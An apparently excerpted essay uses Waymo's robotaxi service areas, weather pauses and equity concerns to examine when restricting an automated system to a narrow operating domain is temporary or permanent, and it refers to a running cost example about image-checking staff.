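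Who goes without the service also depends on where the company draws the boundary. If it excludes the most difficult streets, busy districts go unserved. According to Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster*, Waymo's 2022 test area in San Francisco left out the dense downtown, where people took the most Uber and Lyft trips.

If the company follows demand instead, poorer districts may get worse service. *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System* (2024) describes a loop in ordinary ride-hailing. Companies send cars to busy areas, service gets worse elsewhere, and residents there stop requesting rides, so recorded demand falls further. A driverless service that chose new districts by past ride requests could enter the same loop.

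Route Fifty's *As Self-Driving Cars Hit the Streets, New Equity Concerns Emerge* (2022) lists a proposal to guarantee that autonomous vehicles serve every part of a community. The guarantee would break the loop in areas where low demand is the only obstacle. In areas where the streets are too hard for the cars to drive safely, the company would have to run an unsafe service or withdraw from the whole city. Some communities also want fewer of the cars. Officials in San Diego objected to Waymo's arrival and asked the state for more control over when and where it could operate.

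A pause in service affects some riders much more than others. When Waymo opened its Tampa service to everyone in October 2026, its announcement quoted Scott Young, board chair of a local organisation for blind people, as saying that transport was the main barrier to his clients' independence. Waymo chose the quotation for publicity, but people who cannot drive still have fewer alternatives when the service stops.

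### Relying on a system that stops in bad conditions

When a system works well on most days, people may give up their alternatives, then find the system unavailable on the day they need it most. Waymo made a similar point about its own business in 2025, when it wrote that riders need reliable transport most in winter.

The storm pause of November 2026 fell in Thanksgiving week, when many people travel. It covered the Bay Area, where Waymo's service had just grown to 350 square miles, according to KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026). There was a good case for stopping, because city officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Many of the lost trips would therefore not have happened anyway. The other lost trips were presumably the hardest to postpone.

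World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, which draws on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that the latest predictions of rain and wind were weaker than the mayor's first warning, though the city still expected unusually high tides. Waymo had to decide before it knew this, and riders lost service because it chose to be cautious.

A pause can also come soon after a service launches. Waymo paused its robotaxi service in Dallas in May 2026, three months after launch (Arauz Peña, 2026, *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns*).

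These cases concern riders, but staff who rely on a system face a similar problem. If poor images rise to 40% in winter, the middle monitor passes 39,000 images a month to people instead of 22,000. If overtime raises the price of a check to $7, excluding poor images no longer saves money, because the model's errors on them cost only $5 an image. Unless the operator had planned for the extra staff, it would then have a financial reason to use the model when the model is least reliable.

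Staff may also lose skill if they rarely do the work. The operator can measure this by mixing images with known answers into the ones people check. In the running example, a human error rate of 2% on poor images adds $1 to the cost of each check, enough to cancel the benefit of the restriction.

### Installations that are hard to undo

An operator can lift a restriction by changing a setting, but has to pay for an installation whether or not it remains useful. The $720,000 lighting in the example costs $30,000 a month over two years, but $120,000 a month if a better model makes it unnecessary after six months. The total for those six months is then $170,000 a month, more than the $140,000 for doing nothing. A retrained model can also become obsolete, but the operator can keep the old model and switch back without rebuilding anything.

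Projects on this scale can also delay services that depend on them. According to the Los Angeles Times, an airport representative said in 2025 that Los Angeles International would admit Waymo's taxis once it had finished an automated train. The train has been behind schedule since 2023 and will open in February 2027 at the earliest. Waymo's passengers are therefore waiting for a construction project that has little to do with how well the cars drive. The delay is evidence that fixed infrastructure reduces flexibility, but it doesn't show how much removing that infrastructure would cost.

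The longer an installation lasts, the more its value depends on what future models will need. If road authorities had buried guide wires across their cities in the 1990s, Waymo's cars would probably have made little use of them, because the cars find the lanes with sensors and maps.

### Robotaxi service areas as a test

If narrowing is only a stage, a company's permitted area should grow as its system improves. Phoenix has the longest record. In 2017 Waymo expected its area there to eventually reach about 600 square miles (Fortune, 2017). The area was smaller when the company opened fully driverless rides to its customers (BNN Bloomberg, 2020), and New Atlas put it at 50 square miles. Later figures come from Waymo (2023) and estimates published by Electrek (2026).

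| Date | Phoenix service area | Who was in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 100 square miles | A safety driver on most trips |
| October 2020 | About 50 square miles | Nobody |
| May 2023 | 180 square miles | Nobody |
| April 2026 | About 315 square miles | Nobody |

Waymo halved the area when it removed the safety drivers, then expanded it by about four square miles a month. More than eight years after the 2017 plan, Waymo had reached about half of the 600 square miles.

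The case for using a narrow environment as a first stage rests partly on Waymo's later expansion into a harder, more profitable kind of area. Full Stack Economics argued in 2022 that quiet suburbs were easy to drive in but earned little, because most residents owned cars, while the profitable city centres and airports were much harder. A company that started in the suburbs might earn too little to justify the slow work of expanding. One rider suggested that the passenger area at the main Phoenix airport was chaotic, and the essay raised the possibility that Waymo's software couldn't handle it. By May 2023 Waymo served that airport from two locations.

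Waymo has also begun expanding faster. It announced in May 2026 that it would soon cover more than 1,400 square miles in 11 cities (Waymo), and in October it added nearly 250 more. Service in San Diego began on 1 September with about 50 square miles and first expanded two months later, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* and the Los Angeles Times. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, but the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023. The overall crash rate has therefore not risen as the service area has grown, although a new district could have a higher rate that doesn't show in the average.

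Waymo is also changing the vehicle so that it can drive in more conditions. The sixth-generation system in its new Ojai taxi was meant to cope with snow and fix the problems with floods and construction zones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles*. The Ojai has 13 cameras, down from 29 in the older car, so engineers have to check that what the software learned from the old cameras still applies to the new ones.

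Most of the evidence for narrowing as an end point comes from limits other than place. Even before California's ban, only five of Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas had freeway rides, according to Potter. Waymo is also still testing driving in snow. Its August 2026 statement to California (Waymo, 2026) still lets it change its limits at will, and it has repeatedly loosened and tightened them.

New cities still start small. The Las Vegas service area covered only 24 square miles in October 2026, less than half the size of the first driverless area in Phoenix six years earlier. If each city needs its own checks before its service area can grow, operators will have to start small each time they expand to a new city.

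The size of Waymo's service area is an imperfect measure of what its cars can handle. In November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved driverless operation across the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Waymo also needed the state utilities commission's approval for wider passenger service, which it received in August 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *Waymo Scales Toward 1 Million Weekly Rides After California Approval For Expansion*, 2026). Three months later it still served a much smaller area than it was allowed to. It might have been waiting for safety checks, but it might equally have lacked cars, depots or customers in the remaining area.

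Some businesses may have no reason to leave a narrow domain. A freight customer who needs goods moved between two depots doesn't need a truck that can handle every city street. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, plans to add 200 of them by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on US highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). It is too early to count this as a success, because these are still plans and highways include the same construction zones that Waymo's cars failed to handle.

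On balance, Waymo's limits on place have been temporary, while it has both loosened and tightened its limits on weather and type of road. Smaller operators may not have the same experience. Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026 (WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026)) and had more than 4,000 vehicles by September (RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026)). A clinic or a small factory has no comparable budget for collecting data in the conditions it excludes, so its restriction will probably last until a supplier offers a better model.
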